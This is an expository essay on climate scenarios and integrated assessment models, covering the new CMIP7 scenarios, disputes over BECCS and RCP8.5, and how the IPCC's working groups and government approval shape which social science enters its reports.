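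The new arrangement, the "parallel process", let climate modellers start before the social science was ready. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) explains that the IAM teams decided in about 2007 that they had no time to write new scenarios from scratch. They picked four from the existing literature that spanned almost the full range of published scenarios, and gave them to the climate modellers. The four came from different models, with no common set of assumptions about society. Other researchers would describe plausible societies to go with them later, and the five SSPs took until 2016.

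This worked because economists and climate modellers could both describe a scenario by its radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance. RCP8.5 means a path that reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, and RCP2.6 one that ends at 2.6. A climate modeller who has the concentrations behind such a figure does not need to know whether a few rich people or many poor ones burned the coal, because CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere and a tonne has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted. An economist can treat the forcing level as a target and work out what kinds of society would reach it, without understanding cloud physics. The two groups could therefore exchange usable results while economists still disagreed about growth and physicists about clouds.

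This common measure has limits, because soot, sulphate particles and changes in land use also affect the climate, and they act regionally, so it could matter where they occur. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, report that individual models show such regional effects, but that the effects differ between models. They think the same climate simulation can, for now, be used for many different societies.

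The parallel process also helped climate modellers more than impact researchers, who still need finished climate simulations. In the previous round, the first IAM data came out in 2015 and the last climate runs in 2020. By then, several of the years that the scenarios treated as future had already passed, and Working Group II had relatively few impact studies based on the new simulations to assess.

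### One cell of the scenario matrix

The scenario matrix has the five SSPs along one side and seven levels of forcing along the other. Some combinations have no scenarios, so their cells are empty. Filled cells are named for their combination. SSP3-7.0, for example, combines the third SSP with a forcing of 7.0 watts per square metre in 2100.

In the SSP3 storyline, "regional rivalry", nationalism revives, and worries about security and competitiveness turn governments inward. They put up trade barriers and give global environmental problems a low priority. Modellers turn this storyline into numbers for population, income and technology in each region, and an IAM converts those into emissions. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) puts emissions under SSP3-7.0 at about 5,140 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100. He ran those emissions through FaIR, a simple climate model,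 and got 3.7 °C of warming by the end of the century.

Other researchers then work out the impacts. An ecologist may need only the temperature and rainfall. Someone studying deaths from heat also needs to know how many people live in the hot places and whether they can afford cooling, and takes that from SSP3, a storyline in which adapting is hard. The same researcher can also combine the same climate with the population and incomes of a more fortunate storyline. Comparing the two death tolls gives an estimate of how much harm comes from poverty and how much from heat, which neither a climate model nor an economic model could produce alone.

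But in SSP3-7.0, farms and economies grow as if 3.7 °C of warming had done no harm, because modellers deliberately leave climate impacts out of these scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues give two reasons. Impact researchers would count the same damage twice if the scenario already contained it, and IAMs cover too few kinds of damage for the result to mean much. They acknowledge that their scenarios are plausible only on the assumption of no impacts, and that this matters most where warming is highest. DICE uses its damage function to include the effect of warming on the economy, while the shared scenarios leave other researchers to work out the impacts.

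### The scenarios for the seventh assessment

The IPCC's seventh assessment report is due in 2028 or 2029. Much of the climate research it reviews will use seven new scenarios, which Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026. The scenario names now refer to emissions instead of radiative forcing. Earlier rounds gave every climate model the same CO2 concentrations, which hid the uncertainty about how much emitted carbon stays in the air. In the new round, models that can simulate the carbon cycle will receive emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves.

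The table gives Hausfather's figures for the finished scenarios. The brackets show the 5th to 95th percentile range, which reflects only uncertainty about the climate.

| Scenario | Storyline | What happens to emissions | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
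| High-to-Low | SSP5 | High until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | SSP2 | The policies of 2025 continue | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Medium until 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | SSP2 | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | SSP1 | 1.5 °C in 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
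| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | 1.5 °C in 2100, with more overshoot and then large removals | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

The highest scenario now leads to much less warming than its predecessors. When Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the three previous generations through the same model, each produced 4.6 to 4.9 °C of warming. The old no-policy baselines are also gone, because there is no longer a world without climate policy to extrapolate from.

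The April 2026 paper used stylised curves as placeholders, and the finished IAM runs gave lower emissions later that year. Pielke (2026) calculates in *The Retreat Continues* that total CO2 from fossil fuels up to 2100 fell from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes in the High scenario and from 3,098 to 2,528 billion in the Medium one.

### Who can check the models?

The success of the scenarios gave a few dozen models great influence over which futures governments consider, and criticism followed. Keppo, Butnar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the possibility space*, a group that includes many modellers, sorted the objections into six. Critics say that IAMs:

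- treat people and firms as too much alike
- misjudge how technologies spread
- represent capital markets poorly
- represent poorly how changes in energy affect the wider economy
- cover too narrow a set of policies
- produce results that others misread.

Their general answer is that IAMs differ widely, and that critics blame the whole family for the faults of some members.

That answer is fair, but an outsider has to be able to tell the members apart. IAMs are so large that experts struggle to follow one another's models, and much of the consortium's work is helping modelling groups understand each other. If a reader of an IPCC report wants to know why a scenario includes so much nuclear power, they may have to trace the answer through thousands of cost assumptions.

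Modellers keep a public database of scenarios and a wiki that documents the models, and more groups now release their code. Cointe credits these efforts at transparency but thinks some opacity will remain, because the models are complex and have to serve many kinds of user. Publishing code helps people with the time and skill to run it more than it helps governments deciding whether to believe the results. Those governments still depend on a small community of specialists who have often worked as IPCC authors.

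### Bioenergy with carbon capture

The longest dispute is about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Plants absorb CO2 as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operators capture the CO2 and bury it. The process would supply energy while taking carbon out of the air, but nobody has done it on anything like the scale many scenarios require.

Most IAM scenarios that meet the 2 °C or 1.5 °C goals include a lot of carbon removal, partly because of how the models represent technological progress, minimise costs and discount future spending. Braunreiter and colleagues report that IAMs typically use a discount rate of 5%. At that rate, removing a tonne of CO2 for $200 in 60 years counts as a cost of about $11 today. If only the century's total emissions matter, the model will postpone any cut that costs more than $11 a tonne now and remove the carbon later. At a rate of 2%,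 the same removal counts as $61, so many more early cuts become worth making.

Critics argue that this made BECCS look inevitable. If nearly every scenario that meets the target includes it, a minister will reasonably conclude that there is no other way to meet the target, and that it is safe to cut emissions slowly now because later generations can remove the excess carbon. Options that modellers rarely studied, such as large changes in how people live, seemed less realistic simply because they appeared in fewer scenarios. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson has called IAMs "the wrong tool for the job".

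The modellers reply that they use scenarios to answer "what if" questions, not to make recommendations, and that governments set the questions. *Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek, Hajer and colleagues, 2020) traces how modellers kept adjusting their scenarios between 1970 and 2015 to what policymakers wanted to know. RCP2.6, for example, became a favourite in climate negotiations because it fitted the 2 °C goal, although it entered the official set only after a scientific check.

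The modellers' case for carbon removal rests partly on physics. Warming from CO2 lasts for millennia, so a world that overshoots 1.5 °C can come back down only by taking carbon out of the air. But the physics doesn't determine how much to remove. Two of the new scenarios, Very Low and Low-to-Negative, end the century within 0.1 °C of each other, yet Hausfather finds that the first removes 655 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2150 and the second 2,360 billion, roughly 60 years of today's emissions. Most of the difference arises because Low-to-Negative starts cutting emissions later. It would also put about 1,750 billion tonnes underground, more than the 1,460 billion that one recent estimate treats as a prudent limit.

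IAMs have overestimated the cost of solar power and underestimated its growth, and critics say they have also been too hopeful about BECCS. Both errors make delaying emissions cuts look better than it is. Modellers now take more care over how fast an industry can realistically expand, and EIEE's *Assessing feasibility concerns in climate mitigation scenarios* sets out a framework for checking scenarios against real-world limits. Such checks can identify scenarios that no industry could build, but they cannot make up for alternatives that nobody modelled.

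### "Business as usual"

Users of climate scenarios have repeatedly favored one no-policy future, although the scenarios' developers have insisted that none is more likely than another. The SRES report noted that researchers kept using the high-emission IS92a as their baseline, despite advice to use the whole IS92 range. The same thing then happened on a larger scale with RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5.

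RCP8.5 was meant to be a very high-emissions scenario, with an enormous expansion of coal. Many researchers and journalists described it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more. In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of Working Group II, and Marcia McNutt, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that this description "remains 100% accurate". Others, including Hausfather, had already warned that the coal figures were implausible. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues agreed that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", attributing this to the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

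Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticised the scenario for years, drew a much harsher conclusion in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026). He writes that tens of thousands of papers, policies and regulations now rest on "a foundation of sand", and he doubts that cheap renewables or climate policy explain the change. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong.

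RealClimate calls the fuss over the revised scenarios bad faith, because every round of climate modelling gets new scenarios and this revision had been planned for years. Scientists quoted in Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* add that RCP8.5 was always a worst case, not a forecast.

Both sides are partly right. A study of what 4 °C does to wheat is still valid whatever causes the warming, and that temperature remains possible: Hausfather gives the High scenario about a 60% chance of passing it by 2150, and even the Medium scenario about 25%. It is harder to defend a study that predicted such heat for a city by a certain date on the assumption that nothing was being done about emissions. Hausfather also estimates that real progress explains only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path of current policies. The rest exists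 because the old baseline was never particularly likely. That is hard to reconcile with the label "business as usual", and the scientists who used it share the blame with the press.

Van Vuuren and colleagues decline the simple remedy of attaching probabilities to the scenarios, on the ground that such estimates need subjective judgements that the field does not share. They say only that each scenario is plausible, and that High and Very Low are probably less likely than those in between. They also warn that Medium, which continues today's policies, "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". Users ignored a similar warning about IS92, and a scenario defined by current policy is even more tempting to treat as a forecast. Withholding probabilities protects the modellers from false precision, but people who have to plan a sea wall will still assign their own, with less knowledge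 than the modellers have.

### Unequal futures

Some researchers object that in many of the scenarios the IPCC has assessed, large gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor countries persist through the century. The models place emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest, and give too little weight to which countries caused the problem or can afford to fix it. Critics also note that a small group of experts, mostly from the global North, decides which futures count as plausible. None of the seven new scenarios uses SSP4, the storyline about inequality.

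Van Vuuren and colleagues call these concerns very important but reply that their scenarios have a narrower purpose, which is to supply climate models with data on emissions and land use. The results of those models do not change consistently with who emits what. Van Vuuren and colleagues urge other researchers to combine the same climate results with scenarios of fairer societies, and they have widened their own process with an advisory group of more than 80 people from around the world. Their scenarios do let countries cut emissions at different speeds in the first few decades, but for plausibility rather than fairness, because some countries are currently doing more than others.

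The reply describes climate models correctly, but it also points to a drawback of using forcing as the shared measure. Forcing could connect the disciplines because it doesn't depend on whose emissions caused it, and for the same reason a scenario can pass from one discipline to the next without anyone having to examine how it divides the burden. The same IAM runs do contain regional figures, and governments read them. Leaving justice to later studies is reasonable if somebody funds those studies and the IPCC's readers see them as often as the original seven.

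### Politics and behaviour

The SSP storylines contain a lot of politics, but the model that turns them into emissions doesn't simulate it. In SSP3, for example, nationalism wrecks climate policy. The people who wrote the storyline made that political judgment beforehand, and the model receives its effects as a low or absent carbon price and less trade.

Braunreiter and colleagues collect several complaints of this kind. In some IAMs, everybody has full information and responds only to prices. The models represent a switch from petrol to electric cars better than a decision to drive less. They rarely include futures in which rich economies stop growing, partly because modellers study what they expect policymakers to find relevant. Modellers accept much of this. Keppo and colleagues discuss ways to represent a wider variety of actors, and some teams have added different groups of consumers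 and scenarios of changing lifestyles, though these teams concede that they still model only modest changes in behaviour. The diversity of IAMs is a good defence against complaints about any one model, but a weaker one here, because almost none of them covers an end to growth.

Modellers have tried two remedies. One is to write social processes into the equations, and the other is to keep them outside and organise an exchange with social scientists.

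### Politics as an equation

Almost all climate modelling treats policy as an input the modeller chooses. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, wanted the model to generate policy instead. They searched several disciplines for documented feedbacks between climate and society and connected them in a small, stylised model that runs from individuals and communities up to nations and the globe.

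Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success* describes seven feedbacks. One is economic. Warming slows growth but raises demand for cooling, and one earlier study found that the net effect was to cut emissions by about 3% per degree. Others involve public opinion and politics. When more people support climate policy and the government responds, the policy can make clean technology cheaper, which reduces resistance to the next policy.

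The team used past observations to narrow the model's settings and then ran it 100,000 times, varying what remained uncertain. The runs fell into five clusters, with warming in 2100 between 1.8 and 3.6 °C. Public perceptions of climate change, the future cost and effectiveness of technology, and the responsiveness of political institutions explained much of why runs fell into different clusters. The model also had tipping points. Frances Moore, the lead author, says in UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change* that a small change in public support or political responsiveness can "trigger a cascade of feedbacks" and transform emissions over the century.

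Modeling the political response improves on assuming a carbon price from outside the model. It treats political responsiveness as a cause whose effect researchers can estimate, and it identifies the social variables most worth measuring. The numbers deserve less confidence, because observations only partly constrain the settings and nobody has a long record of how democracies respond to 2 °C of warming. The equations for public opinion, much like the damage function in DICE, rest on limited evidence. The share of runs in a cluster depends on the model and the ranges chosen for its settings, so it should not be read as the probability of that future.

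### Bridging the models and the historians

Frank Geels studies how societies move from one technology to another, for example from sailing ships to steam. His field, socio-technical transition analysis, explains these changes, mostly in prose, through the struggles between established firms, newcomers, users and governments. In *Bridging analytical approaches for low-carbon transitions* (2016), Geels, Berkhout and van Vuuren argued that this field could not be fully merged with integrated assessment models (IAMs), because the two disagree about what a cause is and what counts as an explanation. More computing power would not resolve that disagreement. The argument is more credible because van Vuuren is himself a leading modeller. The three proposed bridging instead, in which each approach keeps its own methods and researchers pass insights between them. A third approach, action research,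 would add lessons from local projects.

PATHWAYS, an EU project that van Vuuren led from 2013 to 2016, tried this by applying all three approaches to the shift to low-carbon societies. In related work, *Aligning integrated assessment modelling with socio-technical transition insights*, by van Sluisveld, Hof and colleagues, used written narratives to link the approaches. The team wrote two contrasting accounts of who would bring about the European Union's target of an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. In one, established companies drive large-scale technologies. In the other, newcomers lead and the public resists big installations. The team then translated each narrative into IAM settings and produced a quantified scenario from it.

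The target is the same in both scenarios, so the differences between them come from the actors. An ordinary least-cost run would not show these differences, because it does not represent established companies protecting their investments or villagers opposing a pipeline. By comparing the scenarios, a policymaker can see which technologies depend on whose cooperation.

Bridging leaves out feedback. Once the team has set the model to match a narrative, the model's results cannot change that narrative. If a government's policies raise energy bills in 2035, for example, the run cannot show that government losing power as a result. Moore's model can represent that kind of reversal, though only with equations that a historian would find crude. Bridging is also slow. People from both fields need months to produce two scenarios, whereas the coupled model produced 100,000 runs. Each translation from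 prose to numbers also involves judgements that another team might make differently.

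## Did the IPCC's working groups bring the social sciences in?

The IPCC has tried something like bridging on a much larger scale. Its working groups keep the disciplines largely apart, so its authors have to carry findings between groups. This brought in the social sciences unevenly. Economics and modelling gained a secure place, while political science, sociology and anthropology contributed much less. When social research concerned the conduct of particular governments, those governments could keep it out of the summaries that ministers read.

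### Separate teams and cultures

Very little permanent organisation connects the three working groups. The IPCC's secretariat in Geneva had 16 positions when Vardy (2022) described it in *Integration*. Each working group has a support unit of about the same size, but host countries set up new units for every assessment. Each group therefore has its own staff, volunteer authors and habits, and loses much of what it learns about working with the others when its people leave.

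The groups could not agree on how to express uncertainty. In the first assessment, only the physical scientists used formal language for it. By the fourth, all three groups did, but each in its own way, so readers could not easily compare their conclusions. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended that every group adopt the scale used by Working Group III, the economists' group. The scale rates how much evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. This was a rare case of a method passing from the economists to the physical scientists. *Processes*, a set of chapters on how the IPCC works edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), includes this history.

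Knowledge normally passes from physical science to the study of impacts and then to policy. Petersen (2022) notes in *Disciplines* that much of the academic literature now follows the same order. This order suits questions such as how much harm a tonne of carbon does. It is less suited to explaining why a flood kills people in one district and not in the next, because a historian of land ownership might start with the district and consider the rainfall last.

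The separation also causes problems when a physical question contains a social one. Governments that regulate several greenhouse gases need a way to convert between them. Methane warms the planet strongly but mostly disappears within decades, so a tonne of it counts as roughly 80 tonnes of CO2 over 20 years and roughly 30 over a century. The choice of period, like the choice of discount rate in DICE, depends on how much weight to give to later harm, which physics cannot determine. Petersen reports that researchers had already worked on indices that include damages and costs, but that the lack of social scientists in Working Group I made it harder to use this work.

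### Service, synthesis and antagonism

"Bringing in the social sciences" can mean several things. Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys distinguished three modes of interdisciplinary work in a 2008 paper, and Vardy applies them to the IPCC.

In the service mode, one discipline sets the problem and another supplies a missing part. The IPCC's first scenarios worked this way, since their main purpose was to give climate modellers emissions figures. A sociologist also works in this mode if their only task is to find out how to get the public to accept a technology that engineers have already chosen.

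Synthesis puts social and natural factors into a single framework, using equations, as in IAMs, or concepts such as "resilience" and "vulnerability", which apply to a forest as well as to a town. Vardy considers synthesis the dominant approach of the sixth assessment. Barry and colleagues warned that it can close down discussion, because it leaves out whatever does not fit the common framework.

In the antagonistic mode, disciplines question one another's assumptions. A geographer might argue that a famine happened because landlords controlled the wells, and that it was not an "impact" of drought. Such exchanges can change what researchers think the problem is, but they can also end without common ground. Vardy gives the example of Indigenous knowledge, which may lose its meaning when scientists take it out of its setting and fit it into theirs.

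Real author teams mix these modes. But an organisation that must produce a text acceptable to everyone has a strong reason to prefer synthesis and little reason to invite a scholar who thinks the chapter addresses the wrong question. Counting the social scientists on a panel would therefore reveal little about how much they could influence it.

### A handshake over risk

The IPCC uses the term "handshake" for a planned point at which one working group's findings become another's input. In the fifth assessment, collaboration between the groups was largely up to individual authors. A task group set up in 1997 was supposed to give all three groups consistent scenario data and advise on shared issues, but participants in a 2016 review meeting said some lead authors had had little or no contact with it. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC wrote handshakes into the report outlines.

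A central one joined Working Groups I and II through a shared definition of risk. In the fifth assessment, risk arose from a combination of:

- hazard, such as heavier rain
- exposure, meaning the people and property in its path
- vulnerability, meaning how badly they would suffer.

Climate scientists can supply only the hazard part of a risk, so the final chapter of Working Group I's report was meant to gather the hazards from the rest of the report in a form that Working Group II could use. Suppose Working Group I finds that two river deltas will get the same increase in extreme rainfall. Working Group II can then ask how many people live below flood level in each delta, and whether they have drains, savings and somewhere to go. Depending on the answers, the two deltas may face very different risks.

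The idea developed at meetings in Stockholm and Nairobi in 2016 and 2017. Governments approved the outlines in Montreal later in 2017. An expert meeting in Trieste in 2018 went further, urging authors to consider climate, vulnerability and possible responses together instead of passing information in one direction.

The sixth assessment also added a fourth source of risk, the human response to climate change. A sea wall can protect one town and speed up erosion at the next. Land that a government sets aside for fuel crops no longer grows food. The older definition covered people mainly as being in the way of a hazard or unable to cope with it, while the new one also covers the harm they can cause by trying to deal with climate change.

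Vardy calls this addition an achievement. It means that an author assessing the risk of a sea wall has to find out who decided to build it, whom it protects and who pays, which are questions for political scientists. It is also the part of the IPCC's framework closest to structural AI risk, because it covers harm from how institutions react to a problem as well as from the problem itself.

In the handshake between the working groups, physicists still mostly passed their results to the others, and the exchange depended on a few people who held roles in more than one group. Such people are scarce because the work takes money, standing and the ability to talk to several disciplines. Vardy thinks cooperation was closer than in earlier assessments, though some of the evidence is anecdotal. He also suspects that some authors censor themselves. There may be ample research showing that political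 and economic power makes poor people more vulnerable, but it is hard to word this so that it keeps its point and every government approves it.

### Measuring who was heard

Critics have long suspected the IPCC of having an epistemic hierarchy, a ranking of kinds of knowledge by how much they contribute to an assessment. Petersen describes a hierarchy with physical science at the top; biology, engineering and economics in the middle; and qualitative social science and the humanities at the bottom.

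In 2011, Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk analysed the literature cited in the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001. They found that the natural sciences dominated, especially the earth sciences, and that political, ethical and cultural analysis was largely missing. They partly blamed universities, which organise research by discipline and so produce few integrated studies for the IPCC to assess.

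In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) made a much larger count for Working Group III. They collected all 33,585 references from its six reports and identified those written by researchers who use IAMs. They then took the 2,108 factual statements in the six Summaries for Policymakers and traced those that cited a chapter back to that chapter's references.

IAM research made up 10.2% of the references on average, three to eight times its share of all published work on limiting climate change. The summaries relied on it even more. In the third to sixth assessments, chapters where more than a fifth of the references were IAM research made up 14.4% of the reports but received 28.8% of the summaries' citations.

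On average, a dozen researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the IAM references in an IPCC report. Most IAM researchers were men, worked in the United States or western Europe, and belonged to teams running one of four models. In every assessment since the second, most of the leading IAM researchers were also IPCC authors.

Gusheva and colleagues counted everything that an IAM researcher published as IAM research, which inflates the total. The 28.8% is also a figure for whole chapters. A statement that cites an IAM-heavy chapter may rest on one of the many other studies in it, so the figure does not show that modelling supplied 28.8% of the evidence. Nobody knows what the right share would be, because a field that answers governments' questions should be cited more often than its size suggests. Still, the count shows that the summaries drew on these chapters about twice as much as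 on an average chapter, which is hard to explain by the classification of authors alone.

One explanation from Gusheva and colleagues is that no other field had combined its results into a comparably systematic form that policymakers could use. An IPCC author with a few pages can summarize hundreds of scenarios for coal in 2050, but would find it much harder to summarize hundreds of case studies on why governments close coal mines, because the studies use different concepts. Another possibility is that IAM-heavy chapters come early in the reports, and delegates spend more time reaching compromises on early material. Delegates may also find IAM results easier to accept, since a cost-effective path for the whole world can be presented without blaming any country or committing it to anything.

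The first explanation makes the other social sciences partly responsible. That is fair up to a point, but synthesis costs money, and the IPCC influences where the money goes. Petersen describes how authors identify gaps in the literature, fill them with their own research, and so become more influential in the next report. Publications on IAMs rise sharply before each assessment. A field that starts outside this cycle is less likely to produce the synthesis that would bring it in.

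The influence of IAMs declined in the sixth assessment. IAM research made up more than 10% of the references in over 60% of the fifth assessment's chapters, but in only 20% of the sixth's. Gusheva and colleagues think this is more likely because other research on mitigation had grown faster than because the IPCC had taken advice to include critics of IAMs among its authors and had added chapters on other subjects. They also see a danger in the decline, because IAMs help to connect the chapters and nothing else yet does. Authors throughout the reports cite IAM results alongside work from their own fields.

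### How governments approve a sentence

Governments can influence a report long before the final session. Some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" during the approval of its outline, and authors can tell from governments' comments on a later draft where objections are likely.

The approval session for a Summary for Policymakers usually lasts a week. Delegates go through the text line by line, and the authors decide whether each proposed change fits the evidence. If an argument drags on, the chair sends the countries concerned to a smaller meeting, which can last for days. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If delegates still disagree, they can record the disagreement in a footnote or drop the passage. Imposing new wording on the authors would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, but the authors are under pressure to compromise.

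The IPCC's authors have some power of their own. The philosopher John Broome recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the fifth assessment's synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on wording the next day.

Many government interventions improve the text, but some are tactical. When governments approved Working Group I's summary in 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the statement that human influence had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. Delegates agreed to say instead that it had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and they kept the word "unequivocal". The Saudi delegation also repeatedly asked for numbers or standard confidence terms in statements that had neither.

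This tactic works especially well against qualitative research. IPCC authors attach a level of confidence or a probability to their key findings, which is easier to do for an estimate of warming than for an interpretation of why a community distrusts its government's flood plan. Authors are therefore less likely to treat such an interpretation as a key finding, however sound it is. This put many social scientists at a disadvantage even before the delegates' discussions began.

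### Three disputes over consensus

IPCC participants disagree about what consensus means. Some take it to mean the minimum that everyone can accept, while others take it to mean a fair account of the whole range of expert opinion. Three disputes show how much this difference matters.

In 1995 a Working Group III chapter on the social costs of climate change, led by the British economist David Pearce, reported studies that put a price on deaths. Economists usually derive this price from what people will pay to lower their risk of dying. Poor people can pay less, so the studies valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in the poorest countries at a tenth of that or less.

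Outside campaigners and delegates from developing countries objected to the figures. The economists replied that the figures measured demand for safety, not the worth of a person. Governments eventually approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries. The chapter's authors kept their figures and protested about the summary.

The delegates had noticed that a technical number depended on an ethical choice, so this was more than politics interfering with science. A philosopher on the team might have noticed it earlier, but the IPCC did not bring philosophers in until the fifth assessment, almost twenty years later.

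The second dispute was over sea-level rise in the fourth assessment, and the scientists were more cautious than one of the governments. Petersen attended the session in early 2007 as a Dutch delegate and kept a diary. The models gave a maximum rise of 59 centimetres by 2100, but left out a possible acceleration in the melting of Greenland and Antarctica. Petersen asked two authors whether the summary should mention that the rise could exceed a metre. They offered a sentence saying they could not give an upper limit. Every delegation accepted it, including his own, although he still thought it unsatisfactory.

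Studies of the distant past supported a higher figure, because they had found periods when the sea rose several metres in a century. But the authors trusted models of physical processes more than reconstructions of past climates, and a reorganisation of the chapters had given sea-level modellers the central role. So there was a hierarchy among the natural sciences too. The IPCC did not give a plausible upper estimate until 2021, when it put the rise at 2 metres by 2100.

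The climate scientist James Hansen blamed the low projections on scientists' reluctance to discuss extreme possibilities that they could not yet establish. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that governments by then needed a full exploration of the uncertainties more than they needed consensus. A levee built for the middle of the projected range will be too low if the top of the range proves correct. In their chapters, De Pryck and Hulme discuss alternatives to consensus, including minority reports, voting and formal surveys in which each expert gives a separate estimate. A survey would have suited this case well because it would have shown readers how far the experts disagreed.

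Defenders of consensus reply that a single agreed position gives science its authority, and that opponents of climate policy would exploit any published dissent. That was a serious concern when many people still doubted that humans were warming the planet, but it is a weaker reason for hiding disagreement about sea level rise. Courts and parliaments also have authority without unanimous votes.

In 2014, Working Group III's draft summary contained graphs of emissions from countries grouped by income. They showed how quickly emissions had grown in middle-income countries outside the fixed list of developed countries that have heavier duties under the 1992 climate treaty. The facts were hardly in question, but governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, in which each country's share of the effort would be the hardest issue. Several governments did not want the graphs in the summary,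 and the session removed them. A paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked caused a similar conflict.

Delegates removed the graphs from the summary because they mattered to the negotiations. The graphs stayed in the full report, which governments accept without line-by-line editing, but ministers mostly read the summary. Some authors complained that it had become a summary *by* policymakers. Political science is likely to run into this problem more often than physics, since much of it is about what particular governments do.

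### Why governments own the findings

The best defence of approval is that the governments that have to act cannot easily dispute the science in treaty negotiations once they have agreed to every sentence of a summary. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, who led Working Group II in the fifth assessment, regard governments' shared ownership of the summaries as a key source of the IPCC's influence. Delegates also tell authors when a sentence is too abstract to be useful. Campaigners have even used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits against the governments that approved them.

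Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, interviewed nine IPCC authors and concluded that agreement among all participating governments is arguably a greater achievement than the review of the literature. The nine are not a representative group, since five had worked in Working Group I and most were senior scientists from Europe. The conclusion is still reasonable, because doubts about human-caused warming were common among governments when the IPCC began.

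Governments' ownership of IPCC findings is limited, because they can approve a report's summary without endorsing every finding or acting on it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming but had the IPCC record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. Some researchers have proposed that scientists stop producing assessments, because thirty years of them have not led to sufficient action. Others answered that the IPCC should instead make more use of the social sciences and humanities, which study why governments fail to act.

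Approval therefore works best for findings that are hard to deny and do not single anyone out, such as the warming of the planet. It works less well for findings about why a particular state protects its coal industry, even if the research is just as good.

### A fourth working group?

In 2010 Saffron O'Neill, Mike Hulme and colleagues proposed a fourth IPCC working group, on historical, cultural and social contexts. It would treat climate change as an ethical and political matter from the start and give the neglected disciplines their own authors, chapters and summary.

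Petersen doubts it would succeed, because he thinks it would have trouble connecting with the other groups and functioning within the UN system. Governments want control over statements about social behaviour or policy choices, and mostly accept uncontroversial statements that carry high confidence, which interpretative research seldom produces. For the most disputed subjects, such as how to design international agreements or govern geoengineering, Petersen favours a parallel process without governments, an idea he takes from the political scientist David Victor.

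A fourth working group would also make coordination harder, because the number of pairs of groups that may need to work together would rise from three to six. The physicists and economists might feel free to leave the study of society to the new group.

Yet Petersen's own account of how the IPCC steers research gives the proposal some support. If scholars write what the IPCC is going to assess, a permanent place for history and sociology could encourage the synthesis those fields lack. Widely read chapters would be enough for this, even if the new group's summary were cautious. Petersen is probably right that the group would not get political findings past governments, since the same delegates would approve its summary. The IPCC has already widened the range of research with much less upheaval, by adding chapters and authors to the existing groups in the sixth assessment.

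### The seventh assessment and the United States

The seventh assessment, which began in 2023, will have its first chapters on climate finance and on irreversible harm, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Just over half of its lead authors and editors come from developing countries or economies in transition. By late 2026, governments still had not agreed when to publish it.

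The dispute is about the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's formal review of progress, which ends at a UN conference in November 2028. The European Union, small island states and others want all three reports before then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya want more time. Kenya's representative argues that a fast process shuts out scientists from poorer countries, who do this unpaid work with fewer resources. Supporters of the earlier dates accuse some opponents of stalling, and point out that oil producers are among the most vocal. A coalition can include both countries that are stalling and countries that want their scientists to be able to take part, so Kenya's complaint deserves an answer regardless of Saudi Arabia's motives.

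Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that an IPCC session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed to reach a decision, the sixth such failure in a row. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining timetables.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
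| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under all four options, the physical science report would be ready in time for the stocktake. The governments disagree only about the reports on impacts and mitigation, which contain nearly all the social science. Under the third option, negotiators would have a new assessment of the physical science in 2028 but would rely on social research assessed in 2022.

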